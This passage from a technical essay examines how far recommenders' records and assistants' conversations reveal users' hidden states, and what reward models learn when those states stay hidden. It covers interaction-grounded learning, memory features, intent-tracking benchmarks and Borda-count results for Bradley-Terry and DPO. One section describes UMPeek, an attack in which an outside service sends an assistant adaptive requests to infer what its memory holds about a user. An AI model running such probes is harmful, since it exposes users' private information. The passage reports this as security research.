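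Answers are also biased if the decision to answer depends on θ. Suppose the video service asks its user how much they valued each video, and the user answers honestly, but only on 10% of rested evenings and 2% of tired ones. After a late opening, the user is tired with probability 0.8, so the clip is worth 0.8 on average and the documentary 0.6. But only 44% of the answers that follow late openings come from tired evenings. In those answers the clip averages 0.44 and the documentary 1.67, so the service would switch to the documentary and leave its user worse off. Statisticians usually correct for non-response by giving more weight to groups that rarely answer. To do that here, the service would have to know on which evenings the user was tired, or at least how response rates depend on tiredness.

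Less frequent surveys burden users less but reveal less about any one moment. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that reduced the influence of extreme users. Over two months, the researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment of the platform. Weekly answers are well suited to comparing feeds, but nobody could use them to work out how a participant felt on a particular evening.

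### When the same click means different things

A standard reward function gives a click the same meaning no matter who makes it. *Interaction-grounded learning* (IGL) instead tries to learn what signals like this mean while learning what to recommend. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) defines a setting in which the system observes a context x, takes an action a and receives feedback y, but never observes the reward r that it should maximise. For a recommender, x is the user, a is the item, y might be a click or a skip, and r is the user's satisfaction.

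The problem has no solution without an assumption that links y to r. The three main versions use the notation A ⟂ B | C, which means that for anyone who knows C, B is no further help in predicting A:

- y ⟂ x, a | r, the original assumption, under which everyone expresses satisfaction in the same way about everything;
- y ⟂ x | a, r, from *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022), under which signals may differ between items but not between users;
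- y ⟂ a | x, r, from Maghakian and colleagues, under which each user may have their own signals but uses them consistently for all items.

AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) illustrates the personalised version with a dog that wags its tail when pleased with dinner and a cat that wags its tail when outraged.

To learn such differences, the system uses the user's reaction to predict which item it showed. Suppose it shows a user one of ten images at random, and the user is satisfied by two of them and saves only those two. After a save, each of those two has a probability of 0.5 of being the image shown, up from 0.1. After no save, each of the other eight has a probability of only 0.125. The system can therefore infer that a save gives information about satisfaction, without being told what saving means.

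This inference requires two more assumptions. Each signal from a given user must correspond to exactly one value of r, and most items must leave the user indifferent, so that P(r = 0 | x) > 1/2. It then follows that

$$r = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(a \mid y, x) \le 2P(a \mid x)$$

If a reaction more than doubles the probability of the item that the system showed, r can't be zero. The original method had only two values of r, so it treated every such reaction as satisfaction. On real data it sometimes favored items that drew dislikes, because dislikes are rare and depend on the item just as likes do. Maghakian and colleagues therefore add a third value, r = −1, and require at least one signal that satisfied users never give, such as a dislike button. In their simulation, dissatisfied users skipped an item 80% of the time and pressed "dislike" only 20% of the time, and the method still learned that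 a skip meant dissatisfaction.

Maghakian and colleagues also tested it on millions of interactions from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The three-valued version received 8% fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks and likes than a policy trained to maximise clicks. It did about as well as the reward function that the product's engineers had tuned by hand. The paper estimates 7% more dislikes in that second comparison, with an interval from 25% fewer to 27% more, although AIhub's account claims fewer negative signals there too. The two-valued version received 34% more dislikes than the hand-tuned function.

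A later paper, *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), proves that when r has two possible values, the total shortfall over T recommendations grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall tends to zero. The proof assumes that the expected rewards of the K items sum to at most some α below K/2, and that the best item's expected reward exceeds α/(K − α). With ten items and α = 2, some item must satisfy the user more than 25% of the time. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to interactions of several steps with feedback only at the end, for which the bound grows as $T^{3/4}$. It assumes that a new context arrives independently for each interaction, so the system's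 actions in one cannot affect the user who appears in the next.

IGL can work despite some kinds of hidden state. A user may enjoy an image tonight and be indifferent to it tomorrow for unrecorded reasons, as long as their reaction correctly reflects the difference. But IGL requires that unrecorded moods not change what the reactions mean. Suppose that when rested, a user skips documentaries they dislike, but when tired, they skip the ones they look forward to so they can save them for the weekend. A skip then has two meanings for the same x, and no decoder can interpret both correctly. Accidental clicks cause the same problem, and Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real users make them.

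The method also misses later regret, as the "See less often" anchor did on Twitter. If a user regrets a binge the next day but never marks it as disliked, the binge can receive a reward of 1.

### How much of θ the records reveal

For tastes, θ = f(s) is a fair approximation once a user has a long history of their own, but not for a new or shared account. Even a perfect model of fixed tastes would probably miss individual ratings by 0.4 stars or more, but errors of that size matter little when one film clearly suits the user better than another.

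**Current intent** can be easy to infer or nearly impossible. A search for how to fix a leaking tap reveals it almost completely. When a user opens the service for the evening and hasn't yet done anything, the service has little more to go on than the time of day and past habits. A few choices can then narrow down the intent quickly, provided the service offers items that people with different intentions would treat differently.

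There is little support for assuming that a recommender's records reveal a user's mood. The phone studies had richer data than most recommenders have, yet found no reliable way to track a person's daily changes. A service can learn that someone is often cheerful, or tends to watch comedies late at night, without getting better at recognising an evening that fits neither pattern.

Records reveal **beliefs** mainly when seeing something is enough to determine what a user believes about it, as with the viewer who has already seen the thriller. A person who watched a video about a conspiracy may believe it or may have watched to laugh at it, and the viewing record can be the same in both cases. Party allegiance is easier to predict because it influences many choices, but knowing it doesn't reveal what a user believes about the claim in a particular video.

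Whether a user would **endorse the choice on reflection** is the hardest thing to infer from engagement alone. Reposts, "See less often" presses and survey answers help, though only some users answer surveys. But the user may never have considered the question, in which case they had no answer at the time for any record to reveal.

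## What a conversation reveals about a user

Someone who opens a video service after a hard day gives it little more than a time and a few clicks, but they can tell an assistant that they are worn out and want a short answer. Language can express goals, reasons and moods that a viewing log doesn't contain, so θ = f(s) might hold better for assistants than for recommenders. That depends on whether users mention these things, whether the assistant still has access to them when it replies, and whether the model interprets them correctly.

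### What the assistant has to go on

An assistant without memory has only the current conversation to draw on. By 2026 the large consumer assistants had much more. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, though which of these are available depends on the user's plan and region.

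OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how its memory feature developed. The first version, from April 2024, saved a memory during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on many past chats without being asked. The 2026 version also revises memories as time passes, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026".

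Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has similar features. Memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. As people chat, Claude saves topics such as their job, projects, the people in their lives and how they like to communicate. On paid plans it can also search past chats. By default its memory leaves out health, race, religion, politics, gender identity and similar subjects, though users can choose to include them. There are good privacy reasons for this default, but it also removes evidence about θ. For example, depression may affect how someone takes a blunt reply, but if a user mentions it in one chat, Claude usually won't remember it in the next.

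The assistant doesn't use everything in its memory for every reply. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks through a user's history only when this is likely to improve the response. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information $S_u$ that a system holds about user u from the smaller context C(u, x, q) that it assembles for a request q in a task domain x. Only that context reaches the model that writes the reply.

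In θ = f(s), s consists of the conversation and the assembled context, not the rest of the memory store. Suppose a user told the assistant last week about a death in the family and now asks for a dinner recipe. The system may retrieve that the user is vegetarian but leave out the bereavement, because it has nothing to do with recipes. For this request, the user has the same observed state as another vegetarian who hasn't lost anyone, but the two may react very differently to a cheerful answer.

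A reward model may get even less information than the assistant. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, with any custom styles or preferences that applied to it. The record excludes raw content from linked services such as Google Drive unless someone copied it into the chat. Anthropic also separates the rating from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may also train on the entire conversation when a user gives a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out.

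Neither company's page describes a reward model, but one fitted to such records could lack information that the assistant had. Suppose two people ask the same question about a drug. The assistant remembers that one of them is a nurse and gives her a technical answer, which she likes. The other, who is not a nurse, happens to get the same answer and dislikes it. If the stored conversations don't include that memory, the reward model receives the same conversation with two opposite ratings and nothing to distinguish the users. As with a recommender's viewing history, Claim 2 requires developers to give the revealing information to both the assistant and the reward model.

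### When the user's intent keeps changing

A user's current goal should be the easiest part of θ to infer from a conversation, because people usually state it. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested how well models keep track of a goal that changes. They treat the conversation as a POMDP whose hidden state at turn t is the user's intent,

$$I_t = (k_t,\; C_t,\; C_t^{\text{rev}},\; y_t)$$

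Here $k_t$ is the task, such as finding a restaurant, and $C_t$ is the set of details that matter for it, such as the city and the type of food. $C_t^{\text{rev}}$ contains the details the user has mentioned so far, and $y_t$ is the correct answer. The assistant sees only the user's messages and the earlier conversation.

The user's intent changes in three ways. They may reveal a detail ("I am vegan"), revise one (Brooklyn instead of New York), or switch to a related task, such as booking the restaurant they have just found.

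The study used scripted users. Tack and colleagues took test problems with known answers and used each as the user's final intent. A language model invented earlier tasks and details that could have led up to it, and a simple program turned each change into a message, with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Every conversation ended at the original problem, so the original answer key could still score the last reply. The main test included six changes, two of each type.

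The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models, first when the whole problem came in one message and then when the intent changed six times:

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
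| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

Every model's score falls by a similar, large amount in maths, on school-level problems that the models otherwise almost always solve. The smaller differences elsewhere are weaker evidence. There were 200 maths problems but only 50 software problems, so Gemini's fall from 86% to 84% on software is a difference of one problem. Three of the other models scored zero on the changing software tasks. At least one of them, GPT 5.1, had used up its allowance of tool calls, so its zero doesn't show that it misunderstood what the user wanted.

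By the last turn, the user has revealed every detail, so the conversation determines the intent, and θ = f(s) holds by construction for this part of θ. The extra errors come from the models, which fail either to work out the intent or to act on it.

Two further tests help separate these failures. In the first, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted after each turn of the maths conversations, and a separate judge compared its answers with the script. It was right 98% of the time after two revealed details and 96% after two revisions, but only 82% after two switches of task. In the second, they gave GPT 5.5 a correct summary of the revealed intent at every turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the whole problem came in one message. So about two thirds of the 15-point loss seems to come from losing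 track of the intent, and the rest from failing to act on it with so much outdated material in the conversation.

Before the last turn, part of the user's intent is hidden. Suppose someone asks for a good restaurant in New York and mentions two turns later that they are vegan. Until then, their conversation is identical to that of someone who eats everything, so no model could tell the two users apart. If the vegan gives a steakhouse recommendation a thumbs-down, the rating comes from a hidden state θ that the observed state s did not determine.

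An assistant can ask the user for information it lacks. *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, includes exchanges in which the user wants help with "that game" and the assistant has to ask which one. Questions like this work well for a missing detail that obviously matters, but less well for everything else that might affect a rating, such as how well the user slept, because few people would put up with being asked about such things before getting an answer.

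It is unclear whether real users would be easier or harder to follow than the scripts. They make several changes in one message and don't always announce them. They also have their own styles and make typing errors, which Tack and colleagues acknowledge leaving out. But a real user can correct the assistant when it misunderstands, while the scripts in the main tests continued regardless of its replies.

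### Preferences spread over many conversations

A user's lasting preferences may be scattered over months of chats. PersonaMem, a widely used test of whether models can find them, has 20 simulated users with fixed attributes and preferences that change over time. As *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) explains, each user's history has 10, 20 or 60 sessions (roughly 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens). The conversations cover 15 areas, including food, travel and therapy. The model has to choose the reply that suits the user as they are now.

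Other researchers have criticised these tests for being too simple. According to *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), PersonaMem leaves out preferences that users only imply, and another benchmark, PrefEval, uses a limited set of standalone preferences instead of a long interaction history. *PERMA* similarly criticises tests with histories of up to 1.5 million tokens for mainly measuring whether a model can find and reason over information, and not how it gradually learns someone's preferences during the interaction.

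The difference matters for the observability assumption. If a user once wrote "I'm vegetarian", the model only needs to find that sentence and recognize when it applies. If the user never mentioned diet but skipped the meat dishes in most of the menus they discussed, the model has to combine many weak signals, as the video service did with its late openings. Those signals may not be enough for any model to be certain that the user is vegetarian.

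OpenAI has published scores for ChatGPT's own memory. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these figures from the company:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements in a year, but by OpenAI's own measure, ChatGPT still failed to follow a relevant preference more than a quarter of the time. The preferences seem fairly plain. OpenAI's examples are a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas and, for an implicit preference, a user who mentions living near San Francisco and should therefore get local suggestions.

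Tests like these need a correct answer to score against. For simulated users, the designers write the preferences first and then generate conversations that express them, so the conversations contain the preferences by design. A perfect score would show that a model can recover the preferences a history contains, but not that real people's histories contain their preferences. For example, if a man has used an assistant only for tax questions, his chats contain no trace of his tastes in food.

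*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu et al., 2026) uses real dialogues to test whether models can extract, update, retrieve and use memories. This avoids the artificial tidiness of generated chats, but it makes the right answer harder to establish. Either the original user has to supply it, or an annotator has to infer it from the transcript. If an annotator infers it, a high score means that the model reads the transcript as the annotator did, and both could be wrong about the user.

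### In the text, in the system, and true of the person

Three claims about what an assistant has learned are easily confused: that the information is in the text, that the system represents it, and that it is correct. OpenAI describes a failure of older memory systems in which the first two were true and the third was false. A user mentioned a trip to Singapore, and the system stored it. After returning home to California, the user asked for takeaway places that were still open, and ChatGPT recommended places in Singapore.

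Li and colleagues' attack, UMPeek, tests the second claim. The attacker is an outsider, such as a service provider, that an assistant deals with on a user's behalf. The attacker can't see the assistant's memory, but can send the assistant ordinary requests and see how it makes the choices they leave open. Suppose the attacker asks for restaurants without mentioning diet, and the assistant picks vegetarian ones. The attacker hypothesizes that the memory lists the user as vegetarian, repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then asks for something different, such as catering for a meeting. The attacker accepts the hypothesis only if later choices support it and none contradicts it.

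Li and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the attacker's claims that were right with the share of the stored facts that the attacker found, on a scale from 0 to 1. In tests on three memory systems with material from four benchmarks, UMPeek scored 0.619 with at most 16 follow-up requests, while the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.100. Some of the earlier attacks were designed to infer people's attributes, and they produced plausible descriptions of a user without establishing which ones the system had stored.

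The choice of requests mattered more than their number. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, the text of the first reply alone gave a score of 0.003. A fixed list of about 15 follow-ups raised this to 0.281, and about the same number of requests, each chosen based on earlier replies, gave 0.651. The same applies in reverse when an assistant tries to learn about its user. A single message may fit many explanations, and the assistant will learn most from questions or suggestions that different kinds of user would respond to differently.

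Li and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon Web Services and Mem0. They fed each service synthetic histories, let it select what to store, and tested 20 items that each service had stored. With only three requests per item, UMPeek averaged 0.500 and the next best method 0.180. This is good evidence that deployed systems hold information about users in a form that affects the systems' behaviour, though the samples are small and the figures exclude anything the services did not store.

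Recovering a stored fact isn't evidence that the fact is correct, because the attack would also succeed if it recovered a false memory. It also doesn't mean that one can predict much else. Li and colleagues also tested whether the recovered claims predicted the personalised choices in three other tasks for the same user. On PersonaMem-v2, a larger successor to PersonaMem with 200 personas, the score for this was below 0.09 with all three memory systems, even though the attack had recovered the stored facts with an F1 of between 0.47 and 0.61. The same gap could exist between a list of true facts about a person and $R_\theta$, so a system may have many of a user's attributes right and still predict their reaction to a particular reply badly.

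The user is in the best position to check the third claim. Both ChatGPT and Claude let people read and correct what the system remembers, which no benchmark with an invented person can offer. But users can't correct details they aren't shown, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's summary may omit details that the memory can draw on, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Many users will also never open the settings.

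### What people leave unsaid

Almost everything so far concerns goals, facts and tastes. The scripted intent in the study by Tack and colleagues has no entry for mood, so a user who became irritated after the fourth misunderstanding would have the same $I_t$ as one who stayed calm. Zolnouri and Cayci point to a simple way that older dialogue systems tracked hidden states. These systems reduced each message to a broad type of speech act, grouped the user's possible goals into sets of equivalent ones, and kept a probability for each set, so they needed much less than a full description of the user.

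Suppose the tired viewer from the video service now turns to an assistant. They are tired on 60% of evenings, and on 5% of those evenings they say so. On rested evenings they never claim to be tired. If they mention tiredness, the assistant can be certain. If they don't,

$$P(\text{tired} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4} = \frac{0.57}{0.97} \approx 0.59$$

The assistant can determine the user's state with certainty on 3% of evenings and gets almost no information about it on the other 97%. Opening the video app late never establishes the state with certainty, but it happens far more often, so it is more useful on an ordinary evening.

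The assistant can also look for indirect signs, such as short messages, typing errors or the time of day. A curt message may come from someone who is tired, in a hurry or always curt. With enough history, the assistant can recognise people who are always curt, but it may still be unable to tell whether someone is tired or in a hurry.

People also hide things. A user may ask on behalf of a "friend", or insist that they are fine because they don't want to discuss a problem with a machine. A student may claim to be a teacher to get the answers to a test. Others don't know their own state well enough to report it. Someone too tired to follow an answer may blame the writing and give the answer a low rating.

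A stronger model would pick up some cues that current models miss. But if a person would type the same words in two different moods, neither that model nor a psychiatrist could tell from the transcript which mood the person was in. Memory of past conversations, like a long viewing history, reveals more about lasting conditions than about passing moods.

### Who rates an assistant

A recommender gets some reaction to almost everything it offers, even if only a skip. But explicit ratings of an assistant's replies can be as rare as the hearts on Meta AI, and when they are, most users leave no record of how they judge the replies.

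People also react in words. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes an automatic method for finding such reactions in real users' conversations with language models. The method extracted over 170,000 reactions from a million conversations, or about one for every six conversations on average. The paper describes the method's accuracy only as reasonable. Training a model on the extracted data improved its performance.

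A written correction often reveals more about θ than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does. If someone replies "no, I meant the 2019 edition", a developer learns that the previous answer was unsatisfactory and which part of the user's intent the assistant missed. The correction comes too late to inform that answer, but it can help whoever later fits a reward model.

Whether people respond can depend on θ, as with the video service's survey. If users are annoyed in 10% of conversations, and press a rating button in 5% of those but in only 0.5% of the rest, 53% of the ratings come from annoyed users. Written corrections probably have a similar slant, because people have more reason to write back when the answer is wrong.

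Removing users' identities makes it harder to correct for differences in how they rate. If a developer could see that one person gives a thumbs-down to nearly everything and another has complained once in two years, it could interpret their ratings differently. It can't make that comparison when the ratings have no ID and are separated from the users' other conversations, as Anthropic describes.

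### Goals, tastes, beliefs and moods

Once a user has explained the task and its constraints, θ = f(s) is often a good approximation for their current goal. An assistant then has much better evidence than a recommender whose user has just opened the app. The approximation is poor in the first turns of a conversation and for any constraint the user has not thought to mention. Models still lose track of goals that the text makes clear, especially after a change of task. The assumption holds in these cases because the text reveals the goal, but a reward model that misreads the conversation in the same way will attach the rating to the wrong goal.

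Conversations reveal only some of a user's lasting preferences. An assistant with memory can act on preferences the user has stated if it stored them and retrieves them at the right time, though even then it sometimes doesn't follow them. It has no record of preferences that never came up. A service with a thousand of someone's film choices will probably predict their next choice better than an assistant they have used mainly for work, though the assistant may have a better idea of why they disliked the last film they watched.

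Conversations reveal more about users' beliefs than viewing records do, because people assert things and their questions show what they don't know. But many cases are still ambiguous. A user who asks for the best arguments for a conspiracy theory may believe it, or may be writing a novel about someone who does. Users' beliefs about the assistant are also hard to see. The programmer who turned down a rewrite because she expected it to fail might have typed the same request as one who preferred a small patch.

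In most conversations, the assumption fails for moods and fatigue. It holds when the user truthfully volunteers how they feel. Otherwise, the assistant has only a few weak signs and what it knows about how the person usually feels.

Assistants have an advantage in learning what a user would endorse on reflection, because the user can tell them. Someone can ask an assistant to stop them from ordering takeaway again this week, or to make them try a problem before showing the solution. Such a request is direct evidence of how they want to be treated when they later feel differently, and click logs seldom contain comparable evidence. But it covers only the conflicts that the user has already noticed.

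## What a reward model learns when the state is hidden

If the video service has the same observed state on a tired evening and a rested one, its reward model must give each video the same score on both. The training data contain judgements from both kinds of evening, and usually from many people, so the score is a compromise between conflicting evaluations. Training on ratings produces an average, while training on comparisons produces the result of a voting rule, which can favour the worse video no matter how much data the service collects.

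### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. They write the value of an option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context and varies from one judgement to the next. In context z, a person picks whichever of two options has the higher value, or tosses a coin if the values are equal. Anyone who sees only the choices finds that a beats b with probability

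$$p(a,b) = P_z\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_z\big(u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big)$$

z can include who made the judgement, what day it was, or which instructions the annotator was following. It can also represent carelessness, by adding random noise to each option's value. The cognitive state θ is also part of z unless the reward model's input determines it, as the observability assumption says it does.

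One of their examples is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. If income isn't an input to the reward model, training leads the assistant to mention the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college.

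### Why fitted scores follow the Borda count

The *Borda count* of an option is the average probability that it beats an option picked at random from the set A of all options, where an option ties with itself:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b), \qquad p(a,a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of options appears equally often and the data are unlimited, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by Borda count. The proof rests on one property of the best fit. At that point, no small change to any score makes the observed choices more probable. Setting the derivative for option a to zero gives

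$$\sum_{c \ne a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c))}} = \sum_{c \ne a} p(a,c)$$

where û is the fitted score. The left-hand side adds up the win rates that the model predicts for a, and the right-hand side adds up the actual ones. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival. Since the predicted totals match the actual totals, it must also have the higher Borda count. If one option always wins, no finite score fits best, so the theorem also covers fitting with a small penalty on large scores.

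With only two videos, the Borda count records which one wins more often. Suppose the video service asks its user to compare the clip and the documentary on many evenings, and the user always picks the one they value more that evening. The clip wins whenever the user is tired, which is 60% of the time, so its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A policy trained on these scores always shows the clip and yields an average value of 0.6 an evening, although always showing the documentary would yield 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

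Adding an option can change how the reward model ranks the others. Suppose the service adds a dull documentary, which the user always likes less than the good one. When rested, they prefer the dull documentary to the clip, and when tired, they like it least of the three. The clip still beats the good documentary in 60% of comparisons. But the good documentary beats the dull one every time, so its Borda count is now 0.63, compared with 0.57 for the clip, and the reward model correctly ranks the good documentary above the clip.

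Borda counts also reward strategic answers. If the user, when tired, falsely claimed to prefer the dull documentary to the good one, the good documentary's count would fall to 0.43 and the clip would rank first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

A second formula shows what information comparisons lose:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

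Here $F_z(x)$ is the share of options worth less than x in context z, with ties counting as half. The Borda count replaces each value with its rank within that context and averages the ranks across contexts. On a rested evening, the documentary contributes the same amount whether it is worth 3 or 300, because its rank is the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild further condition, the fitted scores rank options by average value if hidden context disturbs each option's value independently and with the same distribution. Tiredness meets neither requirement, because it moves the documentary's value between 0 and 3 and the clip's only between 0 and 1, and in opposite directions.

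Some randomness in the user's choices can help, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. If the user follows the Bradley-Terry rule in each state, they pick the clip on 73% of tired evenings and 5% of rested ones. They therefore pick the documentary in 54% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly scores it higher, but by only 0.17 when the true difference in average value is 0.6. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same tendency in language models, where standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

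### Ratings, and what partial observation is worth

Suppose the user instead rates each video by its value that evening, and the service fits its scores by minimising squared error. The best score for each video is then its average rating, which is 0.6 for the clip and 1.2 for the documentary. Siththaranjan and colleagues see this as an advantage of regression on ratings, which still recovers expected utility when context is hidden. They also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

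The advantage depends on the user rating on the same scale in every mood. If the user instead gives each evening's better video a 1 and the other a 0, the averages become 0.6 for the clip and 0.4 for the documentary, so the clip again ranks higher.

The service can do better than either fixed choice if the reward model and the policy have more input:

| Input to the reward model and policy | What the service shows | Average value per evening |
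|---|---|---|
| Nothing, trained on comparisons | Clip every evening | 0.6 |
| Nothing, trained on ratings | Documentary every evening | 1.2 |
| Whether the user opened the app late | Clip after a late opening, documentary otherwise | 1.32 |
| θ itself | Clip when tired, documentary when rested | 1.8 |

Knowing the opening time lets the reward model rank the videos correctly, even though this information does not satisfy the observability assumption. After a late opening, the clip wins 80% of comparisons and is also worth more on average (0.8 against 0.6). After an early opening, the documentary wins 70% of comparisons and is also worth more on average (2.1 against 0.3). The reward model is still a mixture in both cases.

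Partial observation doesn't guarantee this. The clip wins most comparisons if the probability of tiredness is above 50%, but it is worth more on average only above 75%. If 70% of late openings came from tired evenings, a service trained on comparisons would show the clip after every late opening, for an average value of 0.7, although the documentary would average 0.9. This conflict disappears if θ is an input, because each comparison then comes from a known state and the service can choose tonight's video without knowing how much more the user values it than the other.

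### A reward function that belongs to nobody

The model trained on comparisons without θ scores the clip 0.41 above the documentary every evening. The user puts the clip ahead by 1 when tired and the documentary ahead by 3 when rested, so the model's score never matches their preference.

Carroll and colleagues interpret such a mixture as a privileged reward, which judges every step from one fixed cognitive state θ\*. When a developer tries to remove biases from feedback, θ\* at least represents someone's idea of good judgement, but nobody chooses the θ\* that results from mixing hidden states, and it may be a state no person could ever be in. Carroll and colleagues think an arbitrary mixture is unlikely to make the right trade-off between a person's conflicting evaluations. Optimising the mixture can also create influence incentives.

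The mixture also stays fixed at the proportions in the training data. Suppose the user finds an easier job and is now tired on only 40% of evenings. The old reward model still scores the clip higher, although the clip is now worth an average of 0.4 per evening and the documentary 1.8. New comparisons would correct the ranking in this case, but the service would need some sign that the old ones no longer applied.

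### When the state affects who responds

So far, the user has answered every question. If tired and rested users respond at different rates, the comparisons are skewed in the same way as the service's survey answers were. Let $r_T$ be the share of comparisons that the user answers when tired, and $r_R$ the share they answer when rested. With truthful answers, the fitted gap in the clip's favour is

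$$\ln\frac{0.6\,r_T}{0.4\,r_R} = 0.41 + \ln\frac{r_T}{r_R}$$

If a tired user answers questions less than two thirds as often as a rested one, the reward model ranks the documentary above the clip. This is the better choice, but only because two errors cancel. If tiredness instead makes the user irritable and three times as likely to answer, tired evenings supply 82% of the answers and the clip's lead grows to 1.50.

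If the service used regression on ratings, it would then pick the wrong video too, because the clip would average 0.82 and the documentary 0.55. Collecting more answers at the same response rates would make these averages more precise without correcting the ranking.

The same applies to differences between people. Users who rate an assistant often may want different things from those who never do.

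### What data could separate the mixture

Suppose the documentary is worth only 1 to a rested user instead of 3. If users choose truthfully, the comparisons would be the same, but the clip would now be worth more on average (0.6 against 0.4). No method that receives only these comparisons can choose correctly in both cases. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any procedure that turns anonymous comparisons into scores will, for some set of values, fail to rank the options by average value, even with unlimited data.

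The possible loss is also large. Social choice theorists study the *distortion* of a voting rule, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the option the rule picks. In the video example, the ratio is 1.2/0.6 = 2. If the documentary were worth 30 to a rested user, the ratio would be 20, but the comparisons would be the same. Since that value could be arbitrarily high, truthful comparisons put no upper limit on the ratio.

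Random error in people's choices doesn't always provide a limit either. If a tired user valued the clip at 2 and chose by the Bradley-Terry rule, they would pick it on 88% of tired evenings. The clip would then win at least 53% of all comparisons, however much a rested user loves the documentary.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) analyses this problem for people of different types, where each type chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule with its own reward function. The mathematics is the same if the types are cognitive states. Training a single policy requires a goal that combines the types' rewards. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so a well-defined goal can't depend on those constants. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type does depend on them, because adding 10 to one type's rewards can change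 which type is worst off. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards give a well-defined goal, and the natural choice is the average over users.

Standard training doesn't maximise this average. Shirali and colleagues show that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) follows the Borda count as well, and that its result depends on which alternatives the developers put into the comparisons. In one example, two equally common types value three responses as follows:

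| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks response 2 first, which has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 4%, DPO ranks response 1 first. This happens even with unlimited data. The same sensitivity appears in 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric car, where a modest shift in how often each alternative appears changes which answer has the highest Borda count.

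Borda counts can also favour options that nobody likes much. If a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones, DPO favours medium summaries, even though long and short ones have a higher average value.

Shirali and colleagues find that anonymous comparisons can't identify the average reward, but that a little information about annotators helps. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same annotator, they can partly correct DPO's objective. If every type of annotator labels every pair, they can use a loss function that finds the best policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss function that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy. Developers who want to use all the data would have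 to train a separate reward model for each type.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains why agreement is informative. Suppose the video service could put the same question to its user once when tired and once when rested. The two answers would agree only 29% of the time. When they agreed, the log-odds in favour of the documentary would be 3 − 1 = 2, the sum of the two states' preferences. The service could therefore use the agreements to recover the average preference, with equal weight on each state, but it would have to discard the other 71% of its data and know which state each answer came from.

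### Repeats, abstentions and rankings

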